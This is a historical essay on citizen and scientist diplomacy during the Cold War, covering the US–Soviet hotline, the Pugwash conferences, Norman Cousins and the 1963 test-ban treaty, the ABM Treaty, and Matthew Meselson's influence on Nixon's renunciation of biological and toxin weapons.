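Szilard was a cancer patient in a New York hospital at the time. By his own account, he brought Khrushchev a safety razor and offered to send fresh blades as long as there was no war. Khrushchev answered that if war came he would stop shaving, and so would most other people. Szilard also proposed a direct telephone line between the Kremlin and the White House, and Khrushchev liked the idea.

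Szilard found it harder to get a hearing in Washington. In November 1960, a week before the presidential election, Vice President Nixon's office promised to try to arrange a meeting after the vote, but Nixon lost. Szilard had also shown his correspondence with Khrushchev to William Foster, a chemical-company executive, who thanked him in a letter that September. Both letters are in the UC San Diego Library. In 1961, Kennedy put Foster in charge of the new Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

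Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist who worked on nuclear strategy, also recommended a direct line, and Jess Gorkin, the editor of Parade magazine, pestered Kennedy, Nixon and Khrushchev about it. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) traces the proposal to 1958, when it made no progress. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev had to bargain through ordinary diplomatic channels, and some messages took many hours to arrive. At one point Kennedy had two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess what Moscow wanted.

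The United States formally proposed the hotline on 12 December 1962, and the Soviet Union accepted on 5 April 1963. The two governments signed the agreement on 20 June, and the first teletype link opened on 30 August. Neither had to give up weapons or admit inspectors. The Cuban missile crisis made officials want a hotline, and they had a proposal ready because Szilard, Schelling and Gorkin had helped to make the idea familiar.

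The hotline has not always calmed things down. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Washington and Moscow exchanged twenty messages while they tried to arrange a ceasefire. In one, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, threatened military action, and President Johnson responded by moving American warships towards the Syrian coast. Kissinger later wrote that he had used the line in 1971 to "keep up the pressure" on Moscow. In their 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, the United States and the Soviet Union specified some of the events they would report over the line. Washington and Beijing have not yet publicly done this for the AI incident channel.

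### How the Pugwash conferences worked

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific produced a much larger explosion than its designers expected. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat outside the danger zone and killed one of the crew. The accident made fallout a worldwide worry, and this was the background to the 1955 appeal in which Russell, Einstein and nine other scientists urged their colleagues to meet. Twenty-two scientists from ten countries met in July 1957 in the Canadian fishing village of Pugwash, on the estate of the steel magnate Cyrus Eaton, who paid for the meeting.

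According to *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018), scientists attended as individuals, not as representatives of a government or organisation, and a small Continuing Committee chose the participants, topics and places. Russell insisted that the conferences look politically neutral, although several of his fellow organisers were senior members of a Communist-led scientists' federation. The committee later broke with Eaton because Americans had come to see him as pro-Soviet. In the 1960s the host country's national science academy usually paid, which gave the conferences a steadier income but also brought them closer to governments.

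The private conversations probably mattered more than the formal sessions. Szilard recalled in *The First Pugwash* that he learned more from these talks, in which a man could respond with a frown or a smile instead of words. He had worried that the Soviet scientists would recite their government's views, leaving the Americans almost no choice but to recite their own government's.

The Soviet delegates had to satisfy their government. Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, which is based largely on the work of the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, reports that Moscow hoped to use the conferences for propaganda and tried to dictate what its delegates said. Its control had weakened by the mid-1960s, but it still watched the meetings, and one Soviet participant was a KGB agent. Delegates could lose their place if they disagreed with their government too loudly,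 but they had to compromise sometimes to keep the trust of the Western scientists.

Some critics have called the Western participants unwitting assets of Soviet foreign policy. Kraft and her colleagues reply that Soviet attempts to influence such debates are well documented, but their effect on policy is far from clear. Several Soviet delegates knew their leaders personally or worked under senior scientists whom the leaders respected, so an argument that convinced them had some chance of reaching the Kremlin. China was represented in 1957 too, but its scientists stopped attending after 1960 and did not return until 1985.

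Some American participants in Pugwash became government officials. Jerome Wiesner of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology attended the Pugwash conference in Moscow in late 1960, weeks before he joined Kennedy's White House as science adviser. He was later involved in the dispute that Cousins tried to settle.

### The Pope's errand

Cousins edited the Saturday Review, an American magazine of the arts and public affairs. In 1957 he helped found SANE, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, and wrote its first newspaper advertisement, which demanded an immediate end to nuclear tests. In a 1986 interview (*War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Norman Cousins*, American Archive of Public Broadcasting), he said that President Eisenhower had asked him in 1959 to explore whether well-informed private citizens from the United States and the Soviet Union could hold regular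 talks.

These talks became the Dartmouth conferences, the third of which met in Andover, Massachusetts, during the Cuban missile crisis. A participant told the Boston broadcaster WGBH that the meeting became "something of a minor clearing house" between Washington and Moscow. Pope John XXIII used it to ask whether the two governments would welcome a statement from him proposing that the Soviet Union withdraw its ships and the United States its blockade. Khrushchev was willing. Kennedy sent his thanks but was mainly concerned about the missiles already in Cuba.

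The Vatican then invited Cousins to take some questions to Khrushchev. In November 1962, before leaving, Cousins asked Kennedy whether he also wanted to send a message. According to Wittner's *Looking Back*, Kennedy wanted him to convince Khrushchev that the administration sought peaceful relations and that a test ban would be an important step towards them. Cousins went to Moscow in December on behalf of both the Vatican and Kennedy, although he held no office under either.

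Accounts of Cousins's conversation with Khrushchev differ. Wittner, relying on Cousins's 1972 book, writes that it lasted more than three hours and that Khrushchev wanted to conclude a test-ban treaty "right away". Secretary of State Dean Rusk recorded what Cousins told him in the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor*, and had the impression that the meeting lasted two hours. In the published text of the memorandum, Khrushchev talks about industry, farming, Stalin and the Vatican, but not about nuclear tests. The remarks on testing come from a separate conversation Cousins had with a Soviet journalist, Yuri Zhukov. The editors left out several paragraphs, but only on the Vatican mission.

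Khrushchev certainly wanted to discuss a test ban. Five days after seeing Cousins, he sent Kennedy a long letter about nothing else. The two leaders had already exchanged several letters in November and early December, mostly about removing Soviet weapons from Cuba, so Wittner is wrong to call this their first direct communication since the missile crisis. Cousins may have encouraged Khrushchev to write, but Khrushchev and Kennedy did not need him to communicate.

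The Vatican's part of the trip had a more definite result. Early in 1963 the Soviet government released Josyf Slipyj, the head of the Ukrainian Greek Catholic Church, after about eighteen years of imprisonment. The Ukrainian magazine that reprinted *The improbable triumvirate* (Cousins, 1971) credits Cousins with an active part in the effort to free Slipyj. Khrushchev gave up little by releasing one elderly archbishop, and the release showed the Pope that the channel worked.

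### Three inspections or seven

The test-ban negotiators needed a way to tell underground tests from earthquakes. A bomb that explodes in the atmosphere scatters radioactive debris, which aircraft can collect far away, but an underground test mainly produces a tremor. In 1958, experts from East and West met in Geneva and agreed that a large enough network of stations would identify at least 90% of tremors the size of a five-kiloton explosion and locate them within about five miles, according to the CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban*. Five kilotons is about a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb, and the network would do worse with smaller explosions. In 1959 the American and Soviet experts disagreed about how well the system would work, and each group interpreted the data along national lines, according to Physics Today.

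The Americans therefore wanted to inspect some of the tremors that instruments couldn't explain. A team would have to search a circle with a five-mile radius, or almost 80 square miles, for signs of drilling or radioactive gas. If there were 50 unexplained tremors in a year and five of them were secret tests, inspecting three at random would give about a 28% chance of visiting at least one test site, and inspecting seven would give about a 55% chance. In practice inspectors would pick the most suspicious tremors and do better. Three inspections would have been a weaker check than seven, but with either number, a government planning a series of tests would have run a considerable risk of being caught. Khrushchev saw every inspection as an opportunity for spying.

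In September 1962 American and Soviet scientists at the Pugwash conference in London proposed a way to reduce the number of inspection visits. They would put sealed, automatic, unmanned seismic stations in earthquake zones. Outsiders would install the instruments and collect the recordings, and the seals would show whether the host country had tampered with them. The negotiators called these stations "black boxes". American experts had suggested unmanned stations in 1959, but this time Soviet scientists were also behind the proposal.

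Khrushchev offered to accept three such stations in his December letter, the clearest case of a Pugwash proposal entering the test-ban negotiations. The offer did not settle the dispute over inspections. The Federation of American Scientists explained in March 1963 that Moscow saw the stations as a way to resolve that dispute, while Washington cautiously regarded them as an addition to inspections and its own detection network. The sealed stations could help locate a tremor and suggest its cause, but inspectors were still needed to look for a drill hole.

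The misunderstanding concerned the number of inspections. Khrushchev believed the Kennedy administration would accept two to four a year, and he had persuaded the rest of the Soviet leadership to agree to two or three. In his letter he attributed the figure to Arthur Dean, the American negotiator. Kennedy replied that Dean had mentioned eight to ten. Zhukov told Cousins that Wiesner had also said two or three would be enough. Zhukov said Soviet leaders felt the Americans had "hoodwinked" them, and Khrushchev needed some result from his policy of seeking agreements with the West.

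Rusk's record says that Zhukov complained during the December trip that Kennedy had rejected the offer of three inspections and three stations. But Khrushchev did not make that offer to Kennedy until after he had seen Cousins. Cousins or Rusk probably mixed in something Zhukov said later. The record is still good evidence that Soviet officials felt cheated, but it can't establish what Wiesner said. Wiesner might have mentioned a low number to find out whether Moscow would move, without meaning it as an offer.

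In the new year the Soviet negotiators held to three inspections a year. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reports that the United States came down in stages from 10–12 to seven. By the spring the two governments were only four inspections a year apart, but Khrushchev had already spent political capital on a number he thought the Americans had suggested.

### The April visit and the American University speech

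This time, officials turned to Cousins. Rusk and others stressed how useful he could be, and on 12 March Kennedy talked to him privately for 80 minutes. Kennedy also telephoned him the day before he left. The message was that the United States really wanted a treaty and had not tried to trick anyone.

Cousins met Khrushchev at his country retreat and found him angry and suspicious. They talked for about six hours. By Cousins's account, Khrushchev finally accepted that the dispute over the number of inspections was "an honest misunderstanding", but said the next move was up to Kennedy. Cousins may have eased a grievance, but Khrushchev did not agree to seven inspections, and Kennedy had not authorised Cousins to accept three.

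Back in Washington, Cousins urged Kennedy to take a dramatic new approach to the Soviet people. On 30 April he wrote to Kennedy proposing "the most important single speech" of his presidency. Kennedy liked the idea and sent Cousins to his speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, who drew on a draft by Cousins, according to Wittner. American University's *Norman Cousins* notes that Sorensen also had help from a small group of others. Kennedy spoke at the university on 10 June. He called total war senseless in the nuclear age, announced that the United States was stopping its tests in the atmosphere, and said that high-level talks on a test ban would soon begin in Moscow.

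Wittner considers the speech the catalyst for the treaty, but Khrushchev had agreed to the talks before Kennedy announced them in it. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had offered in April to send senior envoys, and Khrushchev accepted on 8 June. The speech may still have improved the atmosphere for the talks. Soviet newspapers printed it in full, and Khrushchev praised it warmly to American visitors.

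### Why the treaty allowed underground tests

Averell Harriman, a former ambassador to Moscow, led the American team. Carl Kaysen, a White House aide who went with him, told WGBH that Kennedy had made clear he wanted a treaty. Kaysen said the team expected to discuss a complete ban, but on 2 July Khrushchev had publicly offered to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Khrushchev would no longer accept any inspections on Soviet soil.

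The ban left out underground tests, so each country could detect violations from outside the other's territory and did not need inspectors there. The American and British governments had proposed almost the same partial ban in August 1962, but Khrushchev had refused it. The negotiators finished in ten days, on 25 July, and the three foreign ministers signed the treaty in Moscow on 5 August.

Khrushchev probably changed his mind more because of Cuba and China than because of Cousins. The missile crisis had frightened both him and Kennedy. Chinese leaders were accusing him of weakness towards the West, and in the conversation reprinted in Patriyarkhat's *The improbable triumvirate* he complained to Cousins that the Chinese had done everything they could to misrepresent what happened in Cuba. Soviet and Chinese delegations met in Moscow in July 1963 to repair relations, but their talks were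 failing just as Harriman's began. Once Khrushchev had given up on satisfying Beijing, he had less reason to avoid an agreement with Washington.

The compromise ended most of the fallout that had frightened the public, but it hardly slowed the development of weapons. Over the next 30 years the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests. By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor such tests as well as the negotiators had wanted in 1963, but the comprehensive ban took until 1996.

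### Eighty votes in the Senate

Kennedy still needed two thirds of the senators to vote for the treaty. He set up a Citizens Committee for a Nuclear Test Ban, which Cousins directed largely from behind the scenes, planning the campaign with congressional leaders and White House officials. Cousins also debated a leading opponent of the treaty on television several times: Edward Teller, the physicist best known for his work on the hydrogen bomb. The Senate approved the treaty on 24 September by 80 to 19.

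With 99 senators voting, the treaty needed 66 votes. Fifteen supporters would have had to change sides to defeat it, so the committee could have been decisive only if it had influenced at least that many. It may have done so indirectly, by showing senators that voters would support the treaty. But Kennedy also had to win over the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. They supported the treaty on condition that the United States continued an active programme of underground tests, kept its weapons laboratories strong, stayed ready to resume tests in the atmosphere and improved its ability to detect foreign tests. These conditions allowed senators who didn't trust Moscow to vote for the treaty, but they also made a complete test ban harder to reach later.

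### What the records show about Cousins

The best evidence for Cousins's importance is that Kennedy and Rusk met him repeatedly, sent him back to Khrushchev after the first trip and listened to his advice on the speech. Rusk's memorandum and the letter of 30 April, which is among Sorensen's papers, both date from the time. Wittner also quotes Arthur Schlesinger, another White House aide, who believed that the State Department would never have proposed such a speech by itself. This suggests that the idea came from elsewhere, though not necessarily from Cousins alone.

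The evidence for what Cousins achieved with Khrushchev is weaker. The most important quotations, including the one about an honest misunderstanding, come from his own book, which he published nine years later, after Kennedy, Khrushchev and the Pope had all died. He had no obvious reason to invent the conversation, but he is the main source on how well he delivered the message.

Drawing on new documents and secret White House recordings, Pietrobon (2016), in *The role of Norman Cousins and Track II diplomacy in the breakthrough*, concludes that Cousins played "only a small part in the larger effort" but intervened at a pivotal moment. Citizens for Global Solutions' *Norman Cousins*, a review of Pietrobon's later biography, credits Cousins with "brokering" the 1963 treaty. Pietrobon's more modest conclusion fits the records better. Cousins probably helped keep Khrushchev interested in the spring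 of 1963, when Khrushchev might have given up, and he gave Kennedy part of an important speech. Harriman and the official negotiators settled the terms.

### Why a defence might be dangerous

By the mid-1960s many Pugwash scientists had turned their attention to anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which destroy incoming nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union had begun to build a system around Moscow, and the United States was developing one. A group of American scientists and strategists argued that these defences would make both countries less safe.

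The first concerns the arms race. Suppose a country wants to be sure that 200 of its warheads could reach a rival, and the rival builds a defence that can stop 300. The country can restore its position by adding 300 warheads. If a warhead costs less than the interceptor needed to stop it, the country can keep this up longer than the rival. Both end up spending more without being better protected.

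The second concerns a crisis. Suppose each country has 1,000 missiles, and a surprise attack by either would destroy 800 of the other's. The remaining 200 would still devastate the attacker, so neither has much reason to strike first. If both countries also had a defence that could stop 300 missiles, whichever attacked first might hope to stop all 200 fired in return. Each government would know that the other had noticed this, and in a bad enough crisis each might decide that waiting was too dangerous.

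There were good objections. A defence harms only those who attack, and it might save millions of people if someone launched a missile by accident. Soviet officers also planned to strike first if they saw an American attack coming, so the claim that defences encouraged a first strike was unlikely to trouble them.

Jack Ruina, who had recently run the Pentagon's advanced research agency, and the physicist Murray Gell-Mann presented the case against missile defence at the Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in January 1964. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical. He became more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings with Americans, and two American scientists who saw him before and after thought the meetings had changed his mind. Rani regards this as strong evidence that the contacts persuaded at least one important Soviet scientist.

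Much of this persuasion took place in a smaller group that grew out of Pugwash. Scientists at the 1960 Moscow conference had suggested a Soviet–American study group on arms control, and Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, led its American side from 1962 until it ended in 1975. Kubbig argues in *Communicators in the Cold War* (1996) that the large conferences would not have had much effect on policy without such a group. Because the same few people met repeatedly, they could return to an argument after a colleague had thought about it or discussed it at home.

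### From Glassboro to Moscow

Kosygin reacted badly when American officials put the argument to him directly. At a meeting in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, urged him to accept limits on missile defences. Kosygin was indignant. McNamara recalled him saying that defence was moral and offence was immoral. He also objected to discussing defences without discussing offensive missiles, of which the United States had many more.

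By then, Soviet scientists had been hearing the case against missile defence for more than three years. Either it had not reached Kosygin or he had heard it and disagreed. At a Pugwash conference that year, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits and a Soviet military official argued against them, which suggests that the question was still open in Moscow. Political leaders noticed the disagreement. In December, Soviet government officials attended a meeting of the study group.

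The American scientists had not convinced their own government either. In September 1967 McNamara gave a speech explaining how defences fuel an arms race, and then announced that the United States would build a limited system to protect itself against China. Nixon redesigned it mainly to protect missile sites. In August 1969 it survived a tied Senate vote, after prominent physicists had campaigned publicly against it.

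The Soviet government agreed in the summer of 1968 to discuss limits on both offensive and defensive missiles, but its invasion of Czechoslovakia that August delayed the talks until November 1969. Soviet negotiators now accepted, in public and in private, that missile defences could be destabilising. When the talks stalled, Kissinger and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, negotiated a way forward through a back channel. Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow in May 1972, together with the interim agreement on offensive missiles. The ABM Treaty allowed each country two defended areas, one around its capital and one around a missile site. Two years later the two countries reduced the limit to one area each.

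### Did the scientists change Moscow's mind?

Kubbig thinks the American scientists helped to radically change the Soviet leadership's position. Evangelista, whose *Unarmed Forces* is the standard work on the Soviet side of Pugwash, agrees that they had a large influence. They argue that Soviet scientists learned the argument from Americans, had access to the leaders, and favoured limits when the leaders came to accept them.

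There is little evidence of what the scientists told the leaders. Rani found very little sign of direct appeals to Brezhnev or Kosygin, though partly because the Soviet government recorded or released so little about the advice it received. Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, adds that the conferences are hard to study because they were private. Soviet negotiators may have spoken about stability because they knew the Americans liked to hear it.

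Moscow had other reasons to change its position. Its missile defence system was expensive and did not work well, and American missiles that carried several warheads were about to make it even less useful. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had also caught up in land-based missiles, so accepting limits no longer meant agreeing to remain behind, as it would have in 1967. American missile defence had become a real programme, so Moscow stood to gain from stopping it. Brezhnev and Kosygin also wanted an arms-control success to improve relations with Washington.

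Rani considers two explanations about equally likely. In one, the Soviet leaders already thought missile defence was hopeless and would have accepted limits anyway. In the other, they were still optimistic about the technology, and the scientists' warnings persuaded them to accept limits. Even then, they could have learned the argument from American officials such as McNamara. The chance that Pugwash was decisive must therefore be somewhat below one half, so Rani's description of the case as a "big win" for track two is too confident.

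The scientists most plausibly made a more limited contribution. By the time cost and parity gave Soviet leaders a reason to negotiate, respected scientists in Moscow could already explain why a ban on defences might serve Soviet interests, and they knew Americans they trusted. Without them, the leaders might have insisted on a weaker treaty or taken longer to agree. Kissinger, who had attended Pugwash meetings in the 1960s, later acknowledged their value.

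The treaty probably did less to slow the arms race than the scientists had hoped. The Soviet stockpile of warheads kept growing quickly after 1972, and neither country had been close to building a defence against a full-scale attack. In 1975 Congress voted to close the only American missile defence site, in North Dakota, within a year of its opening, although the treaty allowed the United States to keep it.

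## Matthew Meselson and Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons

Paul Doty, the biochemist who led the American side of the study group on missile defence, also got his Harvard colleague Matthew Meselson a summer job in Washington in 1963. Meselson later organised a petition to President Johnson and wrote papers for Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser. On 25 November 1969, Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. Letters, memos and a note of a telephone call survive, so Meselson's influence is easier to trace than that of Cousins or the Pugwash scientists. They also show that some officials were moving towards the same decision without him.

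### The building with false windows

Meselson was already well known among biologists for an experiment that showed how DNA copies itself. The new Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted him to work on nuclear weapons in Europe. He knew nothing about them, so he asked to study chemical and biological weapons instead. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview he gave at 94, he recalled visiting the army's laboratories at Fort Detrick, Maryland. A colonel showed him a building about seven storeys high with false windows and said that the army made anthrax spores there because they would be cheaper than nuclear weapons.

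Meselson thought the best reason to give up biological weapons was that they were cheap. The United States could afford hydrogen bombs and most countries could not, so it gained from keeping mass killing expensive. If American scientists worked out how to kill on that scale cheaply, other countries would eventually learn from them.

Meselson wrote papers on this inside the agency, but the White House was too busy to take it up. The subject got more attention when the West German defence minister asked for authority to use the American chemical weapons stored in his country. The request went to a committee of cabinet members, and Meselson found that more officials were reading his work.

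Meselson also tried public pressure. *Scientists Consider and Act on Dangers* (Kramer, 1966) reported that he and John Edsall, another Harvard biochemist, had collected more than 5,000 scientists' signatures on a letter to President Johnson. It asked him to stop using chemical weapons in Vietnam, where American forces were spraying crops, and to promise not to start chemical or biological warfare. Meselson was also telling audiences that American policy could only encourage other countries to build such weapons (Matthews, 1966, *Meselson Says U.S. Policy Spurs Propagation of Biological Weaponry*), but Johnson left the programme unchanged.

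### How Meselson knew Kissinger

Kissinger had an office next to the Harvard biology laboratories, and he and Meselson ate lunch in the same building. From 1966 Meselson attended Kissinger's monthly seminar on arms control, and he drove Kissinger around at a Pugwash meeting in Europe. After Nixon chose Kissinger as his adviser, Meselson and Kissinger ran into each other at Boston airport. Kissinger asked what he should do about "your thing", and Meselson offered to write him some papers.

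Meselson described the relationship differently at the time. The day after Nixon's announcement, The New York Times called him Kissinger's close friend and neighbour. Meselson (1969) wrote to Kissinger that he would be glad if it were true, but he didn't even know where Kissinger had lived in Cambridge. He may have said this out of tact, since he also apologised for any embarrassment. Either way, Kissinger knew him well enough to read what he sent.

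Meselson also approached people other than Kissinger. He drew up a plan, as he would for an experiment, that included cultivating the young assistants who drafted speeches and bills for members of Congress. The index of letters in the Meselson Archive's *1969* shows that he wrote to senators' aides, reporters, the League of Women Voters, foreign diplomats and Michael Guhin of the National Security Council staff, who worked on the government's review of biological weapons. He had declined a post in the new administration that January.

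### The case he made

In a paper on the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 treaty that bans the use of gas and germs in war but not their possession, Meselson estimated that a light aircraft could carry enough germs to kill the people in several thousand square miles, an area larger than Delaware. He argued that the United States had little to gain from this ability because its nuclear missiles already threatened enemy populations with destruction. Germ weapons would be far more valuable to a country without nuclear missiles, and as far as anyone knew, no such country had developed them yet. America's main interest was therefore to keep such countries from developing germ weapons. A binding treaty would do this better than a statement of policy, particularly since American test sites and a large germ factory at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, had made other governments wonder what Washington intended.

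Part of the military case was harder to dismiss. Some germs make most people very ill but kill only one or two in a hundred. Meselson acknowledged that if an enemy army had trapped a large American force, such germs might delay the attackers long enough for a rescue. But soldiers would not fall ill for several days, and nobody could predict whether the weapon would disable too few of them or kill many people, including civilians. There was also no sound technical way to distinguish these germs from lethal ones, and a factory that made one kind could make the other.

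The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the ability to retaliate with biological weapons. If an enemy used germs that only made soldiers ill, a president might not be willing to respond with a nuclear bomb, and the enemy would know it. Meselson would have replied that masks, shelters and conventional forces were better responses than a weapon that took days to work.

Meselson was more cautious about chemical weapons. He accepted that the army might keep nerve gas to deter the Soviet Union from using its own, because an army under gas attack has to fight in heavy protective suits and can force the attacker to do the same only if it has gas too. Kissinger could therefore adopt Meselson's advice on biological weapons without a fight over the chemical stockpile.

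In July 1969 Meselson and Doty chaired a meeting of 29 people at the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Guhin and a lawyer from the arms control agency attended. The Salk Institute co-sponsored the meeting, and its head, Slater, sent Kissinger a summary (Slater 1969). The participants thought biological weapons added nothing to the nuclear deterrent, and were very interested in a former ambassador's suggestion that the United States ban them unilaterally. They also proposed a commission to study the subject before the government announced anything. Kissinger thanked Slater and said the review would consider the suggestions.

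### The review that Laird asked for

The review had begun in April 1969, when the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked the National Security Council for an immediate study of the chemical and biological programmes, according to the summaries in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. Kissinger then recommended a study to Nixon. The Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012) does not mention Laird. In its account, Nixon asked Kissinger to look into the matter, and Kissinger consulted Meselson after the encounter at the airport.

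Laird had been a congressman for 16 years and could see that the programmes were becoming a political burden. Unlike the Joint Chiefs, he doubted that biological weapons had much military value. He also wanted people to stop saying "CBW", short for chemical and biological warfare, because it lumped together two different programmes. If the public saw them as separate, the Pentagon could give up biological weapons without appearing to give up chemical ones.

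His own department delayed the study for weeks. The State Department, the arms control agency and a panel of the president's Science Advisory Committee favoured giving up biological weapons. A group of experts appointed by the UN secretary-general had published a report on their dangers in July. Meselson was corresponding with two of its members, the American physician Ivan Bennett and the British scientist Solly Zuckerman, mostly about tear gas. Charles Yost, the American ambassador to the UN, warned Kissinger that his delegation would be in difficulty if Washington still had no position.

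The National Security Council staff found in October that the United States had no coherent policy on these weapons. That probably helped Meselson, since a clear argument is more useful to officials who are still deciding what they think. The full council spent most of its 18 November meeting on chemical weapons, which suggests that biological weapons were no longer very controversial.

A week later Nixon renounced "any form of deadly biological weapons that either kill or incapacitate" (quoted in Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*). The United States would destroy its stocks, limit its research to defence and support a British draft treaty. Nixon also said he would send the Geneva Protocol to the Senate. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) set out the decision for the agencies. Its first point was that officials should stop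 using the term "CBW".

### What Meselson contributed

At 6.30 that evening Meselson and Kissinger spoke by telephone. According to the White House note of the call, Meselson asked whether his paper had been of any use. Kissinger said it had, because it showed people inside and outside government working together. He added that they had done it quietly, which made it hard for anyone to mobilise objections. Kissinger had reason to flatter Meselson, and he didn't say that the paper had changed anybody's mind. Still, the call is direct, same-day evidence that the president's closest adviser had found an outsider's work useful.

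Meselson did not start the review. In the Statecraft interview he said he gave Kissinger a copy of *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's novel about a deadly organism from space, and that Kissinger later told him it had got Nixon interested in biological weapons. The novel may have held Nixon's attention, but Kissinger's letter of thanks for it is dated 23 June, about two months after Laird's request, so it can't have prompted that request.

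Much of the public anger concerned chemical weapons. In March 1968, about 6,000 sheep died in Utah after an army aircraft sprayed nerve agent at the nearby Dugway Proving Ground, and the army was slow to accept responsibility. In Vietnam, American forces had used thousands of tons of CS, a strong tear gas, often to drive enemy soldiers out of shelter so that bombs and bullets could kill them. Nixon responded by giving up biological weapons, which had caused much less of the anger. He kept nerve gas for retaliation and continued to use tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

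This suggests that an easy diplomatic gain was a large part of the explanation. Nixon could appear as a peacemaker during an unpopular war while giving up almost nothing he expected to use. According to his speechwriter William Safire, Nixon said that the country would never use germs and would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. This is a cruder version of Meselson's point about redundancy, but it was obvious enough that Nixon or Laird could have thought of it without help.

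The official reasons also don't fully explain the decision. The administration called biological weapons unpredictable, yet *Biological warfare*, a book review, notes that Nixon ended the programme just as it was succeeding after 25 years. Meselson's case was, if anything, stronger if the weapons worked, because poor countries would want to copy a cheap weapon that was effective.

Without Meselson, Nixon would probably still have cut the programme in 1969 or soon afterwards. Laird, the State Department and the president's science advisers were all recommending something similar, and the government had to respond to the British draft. Meselson may have helped to make the renunciation complete. The government could have given up lethal germs and kept incapacitating ones, a distinction Meselson had argued against in his paper, but Nixon renounced both.

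Kissinger took less of Meselson's advice on tear gas. Meselson urged the administration to avoid a firm claim that the Geneva Protocol allowed tear gas and herbicides, so that senators could approve the protocol without a debate on Vietnam. The administration made that claim when it submitted the protocol in August 1970. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee refused to accept the claim, and the Senate did not approve the protocol until President Ford gave up most uses of tear gas and herbicides in war. Meselson had the same access as before, but the army was using tear gas every day and would have had to stop.

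### The decision on toxins

Nixon's statement didn't mention toxins, the poisons that living things produce. Botulinum toxin, for example, comes from a bacterium and is extremely deadly, but it can't reproduce or spread from person to person. Within weeks, officials began arguing about whether toxins counted as biological weapons. By Meselson's account, the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep all of them, Laird wanted to allow only those that chemists made in a laboratory, and the State Department wanted to ban them all.

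On 20 January 1970 Meselson sent Kissinger a paper, *What Policy for Toxins?* (Meselson 1970), which argued that the government should base its decision on what it wanted to achieve, not on definitions. He argued that nerve gas was the better battlefield weapon because it acted quickly and could also penetrate the skin, while a mask was enough to stop a toxin. Toxins might weigh much less for the same effect, but this would reduce the load by only some tens of tons a day, in a war that might consume thousands of tons of ammunition. Toxins used over a large area would kill unprotected civilians but hardly slow soldiers who had masks.

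The paper also pointed out that work on toxins would need secret laboratories and factories much like those for germs. The government could not then open up Fort Detrick or close Pine Bluff, and other countries would have good reason to doubt that it had given anything up. Meselson also warned that the president would lose credibility. He quoted a Washington Post editorial saying that Nixon could hardly have "renounced typhoid only to embrace botulism".

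Kissinger passed the paper to the staff member handling the issue. On 9 February Guhin briefed Kissinger for a meeting with Meselson two days later and included a one-page outline of the argument, which repeated the line about botulism. On 14 February, from his house in Key Biscayne, Florida, Nixon renounced all toxin weapons, however they were made.

Meselson says that Kissinger had recommended the middle option, which would ban natural toxins but allow synthetic ones, perhaps to avoid a quarrel with Laird. On the night of the decision, Kissinger's party had misplaced the paper and phoned Doty to find a copy. Kissinger later told Meselson that Nixon cared only about the paper's section on his credibility.

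The documents confirm that the argument reached Kissinger in writing five days before the decision, and that he had an appointment with its author in between. But the story about Nixon's reasons comes from Meselson's memory, more than fifty years later, of something Kissinger told him. Meselson also misremembered the editorial in the interview, replacing typhoid with nerve gas, which Nixon had not renounced. And the State Department was already telling Nixon that keeping toxins would look bad. Even so, this is the better evidence for Meselson's influence. The agencies were divided three ways and Nixon had little at stake militarily, so a good argument from outside could plausibly have decided the matter.

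### A treaty without inspectors

Britain had proposed in 1969 that governments ban biological weapons first and deal with chemical weapons later. The Soviet Union wanted a single treaty for both until March 1971, when it accepted the British approach. That August the American and Soviet delegations in Geneva submitted identical drafts, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972. The Senate approved it unanimously in December 1974, and it came into force the following March.

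The convention's members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins of types and in quantities that they can't justify for peaceful or protective purposes. They must also destroy any weapons they have or convert them to peaceful use. The convention covers toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", which matches the position Nixon had taken in Florida.

The treaty created no inspectorate. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto. The British draft would have let the UN secretary-general investigate alleged attacks, but negotiators removed this provision. Washington could accept such a weak text because it had already decided that it was better off without the weapons whatever Moscow did. That decision made the treaty quick to negotiate, and it also gave US officials little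 reason to insist on checks.

### The secret Soviet programme

The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositary states, but it violated the treaty from the start. Like Meselson, the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, reached his country's leaders, but in the early 1970s he helped persuade them that genetic engineering could produce better weapons. The government then set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that claimed to make vaccines and other civilian products. It employed tens of thousands of people and worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

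Meselson had predicted that a convincing American renunciation would deprive foreign advocates of biological weapons of the argument that the other side was building them, but it did not do so in Moscow. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who defected in 1992, said he and his colleagues had believed that the American programme continued in secret. Opening the laboratories was meant to prevent this suspicion, but Soviet officials could dismiss whatever the Americans chose to show them.

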